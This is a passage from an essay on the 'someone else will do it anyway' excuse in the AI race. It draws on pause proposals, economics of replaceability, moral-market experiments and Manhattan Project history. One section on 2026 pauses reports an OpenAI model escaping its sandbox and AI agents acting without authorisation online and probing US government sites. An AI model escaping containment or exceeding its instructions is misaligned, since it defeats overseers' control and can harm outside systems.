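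Irving defends a version of a unilateral pause in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. Nobody loses their job, because staff move to alignment research and products. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

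A pause on these terms gives up much less than leaving the industry. Suppose that it lowers the risk of disaster by 10 points if rivals join. If they don't, the company resumes with a smaller lead, and d falls from 0.3 to 0.25. With Δ at 5 points, the failed pause raises the risk by 0.25 points. The pause is then worth trying if the chance of rivals joining is above about 2.4 per cent. If a joint pause would lower the risk by only 1 point, perhaps because it would be short, the chance must be above 20 per cent. These figures are invented too, but they show why a pause can be worth trying even if the evidence suggests that rivals probably would not join. The company would also learn something about its rivals that it would otherwise have to guess.

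In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Irving said that slowing AI down might take agreement from fewer than ten people, including the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He said a company that stopped on its own might bring the rest much closer to agreeing, but he found it hard to say whether any one developer should do so. He said the chief executives want to hear only about slowing down together. He called this "a very kind of convenient argument", though he granted that it had some merit.

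Irving also thinks that businesses have barely begun to use what existing models can do, so the economy would grow a great deal even if all new training stopped. This makes it more plausible that a paused company could support itself by improving its products. However, he was describing a case in which every company stops training. A company that paused alone would have to sell an older model against newer ones, and might lose customers to its rivals.

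A harder problem for the company would be telling whether others had followed. A rival could announce a pause but carry on with small experiments, or delay one training run that was already going to be late. Irving uses this difficulty against Alexander, arguing that getting a company to promise to stop if others do is not always easier than getting it to stop outright, because the promise commits it to acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do. But a company that followed Irving's plan would face the same ambiguity when deciding whether to resume, and it would have a commercial interest in concluding that nobody had really joined.

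American competition law gives companies a further reason to act separately. An article in Lawfare considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The legal risk increases with how firmly the companies commit. A company that decides for itself, even under public pressure, faces little risk, because this part of the law concerns agreements between competitors. Irving's pause begins as one company's own decision, but it might come closer to an agreement the more openly that company bargained over what its rivals must do.

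### The pauses and delays of 2026

In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. About two weeks later, news broke that Anthropic had temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. So OpenAI's closest competitor did not use the pause to get ahead.

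Anthropic's decision to pause some AI training after OpenAI did is limited evidence about whether rivals would fill the gap. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's own AI agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet from their testing environments. Anthropic therefore had a reason to stop regardless of what OpenAI did, although stopping must have been easier after OpenAI had done so.

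OpenAI halted the training of its latest models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July and quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had by then called for a slowdown. President Trump agreed with China's president that week to share information about the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. OpenAI had resumed by early October, too soon for a rival to have made up a gap of several months, even working at full speed.

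In November Anthropic chose, without an incident to prompt it, to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the weights are the numbers that make up the model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when competitors are so close together. But Lifland's group, using its forecasting model, estimates that the delay puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

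Both could be right, since a product can arrive six weeks late while the research behind it loses almost no time. In that case, Anthropic has made a real commercial sacrifice but barely slowed the race. Amodei has also promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors, which Lifland expects to slow the race more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

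Amodei disclosed the delay on November 30, so it is too early to say how competitors will respond. The earlier pauses give some evidence that a company can stop for a week or two without losing its place, but they show very little about what would happen if it stopped for six months. OpenAI's return in the autumn depended on new safeguards, and Anthropic's delay depended on a higher standard for its own models. Neither company offered to stay stopped for as long as its rivals did, so neither tested Irving's plan.

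### Replacing one engineer

A person deciding whether to accept a job at a frontier company faces a different kind of replacement, by another worker. In a 2014 paper on career choice, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people who want to do good can sometimes do the most by taking a lucrative job, even in a controversial industry, and giving away much of their pay. He reasoned that if they turned the job down, someone else would take it and do about the same harm, but would probably not give away the money.

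MacAskill's argument works because the donor gives away money that the next candidate would not. An engineer who wants to use the argument has to name a similar difference, such as being willing to report a dangerous result when a manager would rather not hear it.

A company also replaces only part of what it loses when a candidate refuses. It may take months to find somebody else, have to pay more, or decide to manage without. Economists can estimate this effect from how employers and workers respond to pay. Suppose that when pay rises by 1 per cent, companies want 1 per cent fewer engineers, while 2 per cent more engineers want the jobs. If one engineer withdraws from the market, pay rises until companies want only as many engineers as are available, and total employment falls by 1/(1 + 2), or a third of a job. If a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts only 0.25 per cent more people, as it might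 for a rare specialist, employment falls by 1/(1 + 0.25), or four-fifths of a job. The claim that refusing makes no difference is therefore weakest for the senior researchers whom companies most want to hire.

The effect of refusing a job at an AI company depends partly on the job. The company presumably offered it to the best candidate first, so the next hire is likely to be a little less able. That means slightly slower progress if the job is in capabilities, which someone worried about the race should welcome, but slightly worse safety if it is in safety research. The effect also depends on where the next hire comes from. If she leaves a competing AI company, the race as a whole may have lost an engineer, but the refusal may have done harm if she leaves a university group that studies AI safety.

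Irving applies the replaceability argument to safety researchers themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that many of those at AI companies should leave and join governments, which have far fewer of them and where each would make more difference. Researchers tend to think that nobody else would pursue their agenda, but he suspects that the company would do much of that work without them. He accepts that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Irving has worked for a government and is now a founder of a research organisation outside the companies, so he has his own reasons to find this view attractive. Still, it fits the economics, because a company that already has many safety researchers and can hire more should lose little when one leaves.

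Individual refusals would count for more if replacements were hard to find. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, write that developers have asked them at conferences whether they should risk their jobs over work they think is unethical. A developer who objects may lose the job to someone who doesn't. Strümke and her colleagues want AI developers to have a binding professional code like that of doctors. A doctor can refuse to do something the code forbids without much fear of the consequences, and another doctor is highly unlikely to agree to do it instead. They think such a code would also solve the problem for companies, since no company could gain an advantage from unethical work if it could not find anyone to do it.

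A code might work well against their own example, a hiring tool that discriminates against minorities. The profession would probably find it harder to agree on a code that forbade building more capable models, because so many of its members believe that building them makes the world safer. A code that bound developers only in some countries would also leave the work to developers elsewhere.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a coordinated stoppage instead, which would not need the whole profession to agree. It would begin with a survey asking employees of frontier companies whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge to stop work. Staff who would never resign alone might sign if they knew enough colleagues would stop with them. The companies could still hire people who had not signed, so the pledge would have the most effect if the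 signatories included the specialists who are hardest to replace.

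## Experiments on "if I don't do it, someone else will"

People may behave worse if they believe that refusing would change nothing, whether or not that belief is true. Economists have tested this by offering participants money to allow some harm, and varying whether someone else could cause the same harm if a participant refused. In some cases being replaceable made no clear difference to what people did, but in one market it removed almost all restraint.

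### A mouse's life for €10

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered participants €10 to let the experimenters kill a healthy young mouse. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and no longer needed them, so all would have died without the experiment, but a participant who turned down the money saved one. Of those who decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money. Other participants traded as buyers and sellers, and a mouse died whenever a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20. In two-person markets, 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less, and in a larger market 75.9 per cent did.

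Most sellers in the two-person market let the mouse die, although nobody could replace them and they could save it just by refusing to sell. The larger market had seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, so a seller who held back could lose the sale to a competitor. A University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), suggests that traders in larger markets could tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." But the share of sellers who let the mouse die was only about 4 percentage points higher in the larger market, so this excuse explains little of the markets' effect.

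The comparison between lone deciders and traders also had a flaw. The lone deciders chose once, while the traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price that each seller accepted in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants in Zurich could receive up to 20 Swiss francs by giving up a 60-franc donation, enough for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some decided alone and some bargained in pairs, for either one round or ten. These are the shares who were willing to accept 10 francs or less at least once:

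| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds in a market, as Falk and Szech did, produces a large gap. The gap almost disappears when the number of rounds is the same, and the difference that remains after ten rounds is not statistically significant.

Participants had more chances to lapse because they made the decision in ten rounds. Among those who decided alone, 57 changed their price at least once. Of these, 51 would have accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 24 would have done so in every round. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who have behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another. That excuse would have nothing to do with being replaceable.

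### Groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested replaceability more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They again offered people €10 for a mouse's life, and 46.0 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone took the money. Another 128 people decided at the same time in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member could take €10, but if even one did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, and all the mice died.

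Members of a group had good reason to think that refusing would achieve nothing. If the seven others behaved like people deciding alone, each had a 54 per cent chance of refusing, and the chance that all seven would refuse was about 1.3 per cent (0.54 to the seventh power). Falk and colleagues compare the groups to a firing squad, in which each member knows that the prisoner will probably die even if that member doesn't fire.

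They also give a simple rule for when a person who cares only about consequences would take the money. Suppose the death of the eight mice is as bad for her as losing c times €10, and she thinks her choice has probability p of being pivotal. Refusing costs her €10 and saves the mice only with probability p, so she takes the money if p × c is 1 or less. If she would need €50 to let the mice die when the choice was hers alone, c is 5, and she takes €10 if she thinks the chance of being pivotal is 20 per cent or lower. She can do this without caring less about the mice or deceiving herself.

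Under this rule, acting on the excuse can make it true. When one person takes the money because the others probably will, the others' choices become less likely to affect whether the mice die, which gives them a reason to take it too. Falk and colleagues estimate that participants in the groups would have found the death of eight mice as bad, on average, as losing about €71, but most took €10 and all the mice died.

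The results were similar when the researchers replaced the mice with €15 donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took €10 for themselves and gave up the donation, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups. When the groups played again after learning that somebody had destroyed their donation, the share who took the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. The share hardly changed among people deciding alone.

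In a further version, group members took turns and could see what the earlier ones had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose after that took the money. The other eight refused even though they knew for certain that refusing could not save the donation. They may have thought that they should not take the money whatever the effect, which is close to Williams's idea of integrity, or they may have misunderstood the game. In the groups that chose simultaneously, about 18 per cent of those who saw no chance of being pivotal still refused.

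Falk and colleagues found no sign that participants exaggerated how replaceable they were to excuse their choices. Participants in the charity groups greatly overestimated the chance that their choice would be pivotal. Observers who had no such choice to make and were paid for accurate predictions gave similar estimates, so the participants' beliefs do not seem to have been self-serving. But the rules of this game were simple and explicit, and a technologist who wonders what a rival would do has much more room to believe what is convenient.

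### When a norm condemns the act

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found signs that people use the replacement excuse less when others clearly disapprove of what they are doing. In the 2017 version of the paper, they reported that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that where no norm existed, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise do so. In the 2023 version, they concluded only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm "can limit" the excuse.

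In an earlier talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) said that participants who faced a clear norm behaved as if they looked only at their own conduct. George the chemist does much the same when he refuses to work on weapons that somebody else will develop. But George acts from his own commitment, whereas these participants may have been following what they took to be the general opinion.

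If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse should be especially effective in frontier AI, where people who agree about the danger still disagree about whether building the technology is wrong. The binding professional code that Strümke and her colleagues propose might then both make replacements harder to find and make the excuse less persuasive to people who could still be replaced. This is speculative, and the largest experiment on markets suggests that disapproval alone may not be enough.

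### Markets in which anyone can step in

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman ran experiments in which trading deprived children of vaccines. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously on computers in Amsterdam. Each time a buyer and a seller traded, they shared a profit, and the experimenters cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. The donation would have bought four doses of measles vaccine, enough for two people.

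The profit shrank as trading went on, while the harm stayed the same. The first fifth of the trades gave the two traders €3.80 to share, and the next fifth €2.40. After that the profit was lower than the donation, falling to 60 cents, then 40, and then 20 for the last fifth. All traders faced the same prices at any moment, so nobody had a special financial reason to be the one who traded.

Ziegler and colleagues ran three versions of the market, with 100 participants each, that differed in how many units one person could trade. When the limit was one or three units, a trader who held back reduced the number of donations the market could destroy. When each person could trade all 15 units, someone else could make any trade that one trader refused.

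| Limit per trader | Units available in the market | Share of units traded | Traders who attempted the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 (no real limit) | 15 | 99% | 83% |

The markets with limits of 3 and 15 had the same number of units and the same profits. Removing the limit raised the share of people who tried to make the worst trades by 51 percentage points. When participants in the unlimited market decided alone, only 9 per cent would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

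The first row is also relevant to the dispute about Falk and Szech. Ziegler and colleagues compared the market with a limit of one unit to people who decided alone for the same number of rounds. In the first round, 62 per cent of traders cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less, against 49 per cent of those deciding alone, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Over four rounds, 89 per cent of traders and 59 per cent of lone deciders did so at least once. Bartling and colleagues had found no such difference, so it is still uncertain whether markets make people behave worse when each trader can prevent some of the harm. The increase in the unlimited market is much larger and does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

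The results do not fit the explanation that a few callous traders produced the jump by doing all the trading that others refused. Ziegler and colleagues had measured how much money each participant wanted for cancelling a donation. Even among those who wanted more than the median amount, 72 per cent tried to make the least profitable trades in the unlimited market. The researchers also formed groups without the people who cared most and least about the donations, and told the members so. These groups still traded 99.8 per cent of the units.

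The remaining explanation is that people traded because they expected others to trade. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues showed some new participants in unlimited markets an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make a particular late trade, and showed others a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 of the other nine traders to be active, and the second group expected about 3.6. Among those who had to make the first offers, 70 per cent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 per cent of the second.

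This is good evidence that expectations about others change behaviour, but weaker evidence about why. Seeing that 8.5 people had tried to trade might persuade a participant that refusing is useless, or it might make trading look normal. In related sessions, the researchers also asked traders for the probability that the next trade depended on them, and the traders' answers did not correlate with the number of active traders they expected. The question may have been too hard, or some people may have followed the crowd without working out whether they were pivotal. But conformity cannot easily explain the whole jump, because the unlimited market differed from the others only in its rules.

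### Why the norms did not change

After the trading, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants to rate how socially appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation for €1. Participants earned €2 if they gave the most common answer in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. They rated cancelling as slightly less inappropriate in a market than when deciding alone, but the average rating was no better than "somewhat socially inappropriate". Ratings did not differ significantly between the three markets, even though people in the unlimited market cancelled donations far more often than people in the other two.

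Bandura's theory predicts this combination because it holds that people who disengage keep their moral standards. A trader who thinks "the others will do it anyway" might feel no guilt about cancelling a vaccine donation and still say, if asked, that doing so is wrong.

But the rule from the mouse experiment predicts the same combination without any disengagement. A trader may care about the vaccines as much as ever and conclude that her refusal would save none of them. In the unlimited market she would have been almost exactly right, since the groups traded 99 per cent of the units. The researchers could not tell the two accounts apart because they did not measure guilt. They also asked only about a trade that earned €1, and people who condemn that trade might still excuse a 20-cent trade that somebody else was waiting to make.

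Refusing one of the last trades cost a trader at most 20 cents. A trader who thought refusing was useless but disliked being the one who cancelled the vaccines could have stayed out at almost no cost, but very few did. Those who traded either saw nothing wrong with doing a harm that would happen anyway, or had stopped thinking of it as something they were doing.

After participants had traded several units each, they also wanted about 20 cents less to cancel a €1.50 donation when they decided alone again. Believing that refusal was useless in the market is no reason to value vaccines less when deciding alone, so the drop looks like a change in how much people cared, as one would expect if disengagement takes hold gradually. But the drop was about as large in the market with a limit of three units, where traders were pivotal, so being replaceable does not seem to have caused it.

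A 2016 experiment by Falk and Szech, cited by Ziegler and colleagues, provides better evidence for disengagement. Almost a third of the participants paid to make it less clear that their own choice decided a morally questionable outcome. Paying for less influence over the outcome makes sense if they wanted to feel less responsible, but not if they cared only about the outcome itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's. Participants in the unlimited market recognised a norm against what they were doing, but it hardly restrained them. The norm may have been too mild, since people called the trades only somewhat inappropriate. A fast market where everyone can see the profits going to somebody else may also weaken a norm that would hold in a calmer setting. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

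### What the excuse does to beliefs about others

Most of these participants were students, but Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,369 people chosen to represent the German population. In one question, participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that took as long, cost €25 more and emitted 156 kilograms less carbon dioxide. The journey was imaginary, but the researchers randomly selected a fifth of the participants and gave one of their choices real consequences. Those who had chosen the flight could receive €25, while for those who had chosen the train, the researchers could fund an equivalent cut in emissions.

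Some participants first read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take their seat. They were 5.5 points more likely to choose the flight than participants who didn't. A similar statement about a cheap T-shirt had a similar but less certain effect, and one about apples from New Zealand had no clear effect. These preliminary results suggest that merely mentioning the excuse can influence some adults, though much less than the unlimited market influenced students.

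Participants who read the excuse also thought that other people were more selfish. Their estimate of how many others would choose the flight rose by 3.7 points, which might be a sensible inference from being told that somebody else might take the seat. But a different group read that the seat might stay empty if they did not fly. Danzer and Holzmann expected this to lower the estimates, because it suggests that other people are not keen to fly. Instead, it raised them by 6 points and made participants 12.1 points more likely to choose the flight themselves.

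Danzer and Holzmann think that people may have distorted their beliefs to make a selfish choice more acceptable. Participants gave their estimates after choosing, so those who had picked the flight could have convinced themselves that most people would do the same. They might also have assumed that others were like them, without wanting an excuse. If technologists do something similar, those who work at an AI company could come to see its rivals as more reckless than they are. But the survey measured beliefs about how common a selfish choice is, not about whether a particular competitor is worse.

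The excuse might also weaken support for rules that would bind everyone. In *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), participants bought goods that caused carbon emissions, either as the only buyer or in a market shared with one other person. Those who shared a market were 5 points less likely to vote for a carbon price if the revenue went into the general state budget. Under two other ways of using the revenue, sharing the market made no such difference. This weakly supports the suspicion in *Plan 1 and Plan 2* that people who feel caught in a race will find reasons to oppose an international halt.

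### No experiment with a worse replacement

In all these experiments, the replacement does the same harm that the person who refused would have done. People who make the "someone worse" argument claim that the replacement would do more.

Politicians have made both claims in defence of arms sales. Ziegler and colleagues report that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both argued that if Britain stopped supplying weapons, somebody else would, which is the replacement excuse. Johnson went further when members of parliament wanted to suspend sales to Saudi Arabia over allegations that it had used British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that other Western countries would fill the space "with nothing like the same compunctions or criteria or respect for humanitarian law".

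If Johnson was right about the other countries, he had a reason for Britain to keep selling. But a supplier's scruples protect civilians only if they lead it to refuse some sales or to impose conditions that the buyer obeys. Falk and colleagues call Johnson's version a refinement of the usual excuse because it appeals to good side effects of taking part. They suspect that such appeals are often excuses too, but their experiments do not test this.

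There appears to be no experiment in which the replacement does more harm than the person who declines. Ziegler and colleagues review the research on replaceability and mention none. Abellan, in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, planned an online market with one, two or four possible buyers, each of whom would harm the third party in the same way. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, no player could withdraw and leave the race to somebody more reckless.

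An experiment to test "someone worse" would not be difficult to design. A participant could cancel one vaccine donation and be paid for it, or refuse and pass the decision to someone certain to cancel three. Cancelling the one donation would then save two. This might persuade many of the people who refused to take money even when refusing was useless, because they would now have a reason other than the money. It might also attract people who wanted the money and were glad to have a better reason for taking it. Until somebody runs this experiment, the laboratory evidence applies to "someone worse" only by analogy.

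### From a laboratory to a career

Falk and colleagues offered €10, and the last trades in Amsterdam were worth a few cents, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI. Nobody knows whether the effect of being replaceable is stronger or weaker at stakes of that size. People may take a decision more seriously when more money is involved, but a large salary also gives them more reason to want an excuse.

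The Amsterdam traders were 21 years old on average and had 14 seconds to respond at each step. They knew exactly what harm a trade would do, and the computer replaced a reluctant trader at once. Engineers can think about a job for years, but its harm is uncertain and a replacement may take months to arrive. They also have colleagues who know what they do, while the traders were anonymous. These differences could weaken the excuse for engineers, though daily contact with people who accept it could strengthen it.

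Engineers also choose where they work, whereas the researchers assigned people to markets at random. Ziegler and colleagues cite a study by Schneider, Brun and Weber in which morally questionable tasks came to pay more, and people sorted themselves into or out of them. The staff of an industry with a bad reputation may therefore be people who never objected much to the work. In frontier AI, some staff joined because they feared the technology, and no experiment has recruited people like that.

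Falk and colleagues give one example from a real career. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide the energy company Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company would just have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". He said this after serving a prison sentence, and may have thought differently while he still had the job.

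## Manhattan Project scientists after the German threat ended

The history of the atomic bomb comes close to an experiment on the "someone worse" argument, though nobody has yet run an actual one. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, because they feared that Nazi Germany would otherwise have the weapon first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. If fear of Germany kept these scientists at work, we would expect some to stop or reconsider once that fear had gone. Some did reconsider, but only one is known to have left the project.

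The physicist Richard Feynman was working on his doctorate when the project recruited him. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he recalls that he knew of no reason the Germans couldn't build a bomb if the Americans could, so he felt he should help to "protect civilization". His reasoning included premises 1 and 2 of the "someone worse" argument, that somebody could soon build the weapon and that it would be terrible for Hitler's government to have it.

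### What the Allies knew about a German bomb

In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that American scientists' fears peaked in mid-1942. In June of that year Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also self-serving, because Compton wanted the American work to go faster. At about the same time, as the American work was speeding up, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and stopped giving it priority.

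By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was not making meaningful progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. The American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress in February that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he described the race in the past tense. In November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for someone in Groves's position, because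 even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Most of the scientists knew less than this. In a comment on *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the historian Stan Norris says that Groves tried to limit the news from Alsos so that they would keep working. Norris thinks Goudsmit probably passed some of it on, but it is unclear how many people heard it, and when. A committee of Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe.

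For most of the staff, the German threat ended on 8 May 1945, when Germany surrendered. The first bomb test took place on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make atomic weapons. So the scientists kept working on the bomb for almost ten weeks before the test with no reason to fear that any enemy would use one in that war.

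### Joseph Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico early in 1944 with the British delegation. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner that March at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany. He also inferred from how long the Americans were taking that the Germans would not build a bomb first. Late in the year James Chadwick, who led the British delegation, told him what intelligence had found. According to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat said in emails near the end of his life that this news, not Groves's remark, made him decide to leave.

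Security officers produced a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they had invented much of it, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Glover argued that a refusal on principle can make weapons work a little less respectable among a scientist's colleagues. Security officers made sure that Rotblat's refusal could not have this effect. Within a few months of Rotblat's departure, the physicist Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat had belonged to, called a meeting to ask why they were still building the bomb. The people who came may have known only that Rotblat had gone home to be nearer his family.

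### The reasons Rotblat heard for staying

Rotblat heard several reasons why scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave, in conversations before he announced his decision to leave and in others much later. The most common was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. None of Bandura's mechanisms fits this very well, because wanting to know a result is a motive for continuing rather than an excuse for it. Putting off the debate did let them finish the work without facing the moral question, but Rotblat doesn't say they put it off for that reason.

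Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. This belief has the form of moral justification, but it might also have been true, and a person whose self-sanctions were working well could have accepted it.

A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but kept working because they feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. They had not disengaged in Bandura's sense, because they still thought the work was wrong, or at least no longer justified.

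Rotblat thought all these scientists were a minority. Most, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Leaving the decision to others looks like displacement of responsibility, more than anything else on his list. But moral disengagement silences scruples, and if Rotblat was right, most of the scientists had none to silence. He could also have been wrong, because some may have had scruples they did not discuss with him.

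Nobody on Rotblat's list says that someone worse would build the bomb if they stopped. That argument had brought these people to Los Alamos, but they stayed for other reasons, some of them ordinary.

### Doubts about Rotblat's account

Rotblat published this account forty years after the event and warned readers that he had left out personal matters that might be important. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was partly pushed out. As Wellerstein summarises the argument, a diplomatic quarrel broke out in December 1944 over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and visit their former chief, a known Communist. Groves worried that they would take secrets with them. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing non-British members from his delegation, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship.

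Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" Rotblat published, "but no less noble". Chadwick also saw advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where he could revive the physics department. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with some of what he wrote.

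Norris raised a different problem, that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves. Rotblat's answer, in a 1998 interview, was that he could see from the beginning that his fears about Germany were unfounded, given the size of the American effort, but he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Groves had given the British much the same reason for discounting their intelligence. But Rotblat acted once the evidence became strong, while Groves had other reasons to carry on.

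If Brown is right, though, Rotblat may have had a second reason for leaving, and his is the one clear case of a scientist leaving when the German threat ended. The news about Germany and the quarrel over the French came within weeks of each other, so the timing can't show which mattered more. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. That makes him a less straightforward hero, but he did ask to leave when his stated reason for being there no longer applied.

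### Those who stayed at Los Alamos

Feynman kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat, and he says it never crossed his mind to reconsider. "I simply didn’t think, okay?" He calls this immoral. He had already decided to do the work, everyone around him was working extremely hard to make the bomb succeed, and he kept trying too. He doesn't describe any excuse, and he may not have needed one if nothing had activated his self-sanctions.

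In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson describes a meeting he called early in 1945 on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, advised him not to hold it, then came and dominated it. About twenty people attended. Oppenheimer pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. He argued that they would plan the peace badly if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible, and that the army might well keep the weapon secret after the war. Those present agreed that the laboratory should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

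This argument is serious, because anyone who could see that other countries would eventually build such weapons had reason to want the world warned. But Wilson, looking back, called it a "rationalization". He had joined to fight the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly", according to the quotations collected in Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), and he later wished he had walked away when Germany was beaten. The same collection quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè as saying, on hearing that Hitler was dead, "We have been too late." Segrè seems to have still seen Germany as the reason for building the bomb.

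The project's leaders had less need of a new reason to continue. As early as May 1943, a policy committee had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, and Byers finds no record that anyone systematically considered using it in Europe. In March 1945 Groves and the under-secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also warned that holding back would harm the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. This worry had nothing to do with any rival and would have grown as the project spent more money.

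### Dissent in Chicago

The Chicago scientists had solved their main problems by then and had more time to think. On 11 June, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) states that the "compelling reason" for building the weapon so fast was fear that Germany could build one and would use it without moral constraint. With that fear gone, the committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a sudden attack would make it much harder to persuade other countries to accept international control. A censor blacked out one sentence, which Wellerstein (2012) deciphered in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. It appears to express a fear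 that other nations would come to see America as "a nascent Germany".

Franck and colleagues did not ask for the work to stop. If no international agreement was possible, they wrote, the United States should delay the arms race until it could build a substantial stockpile, which would take about five or six years. They changed their minds about using the bomb more than about making it. Within days, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

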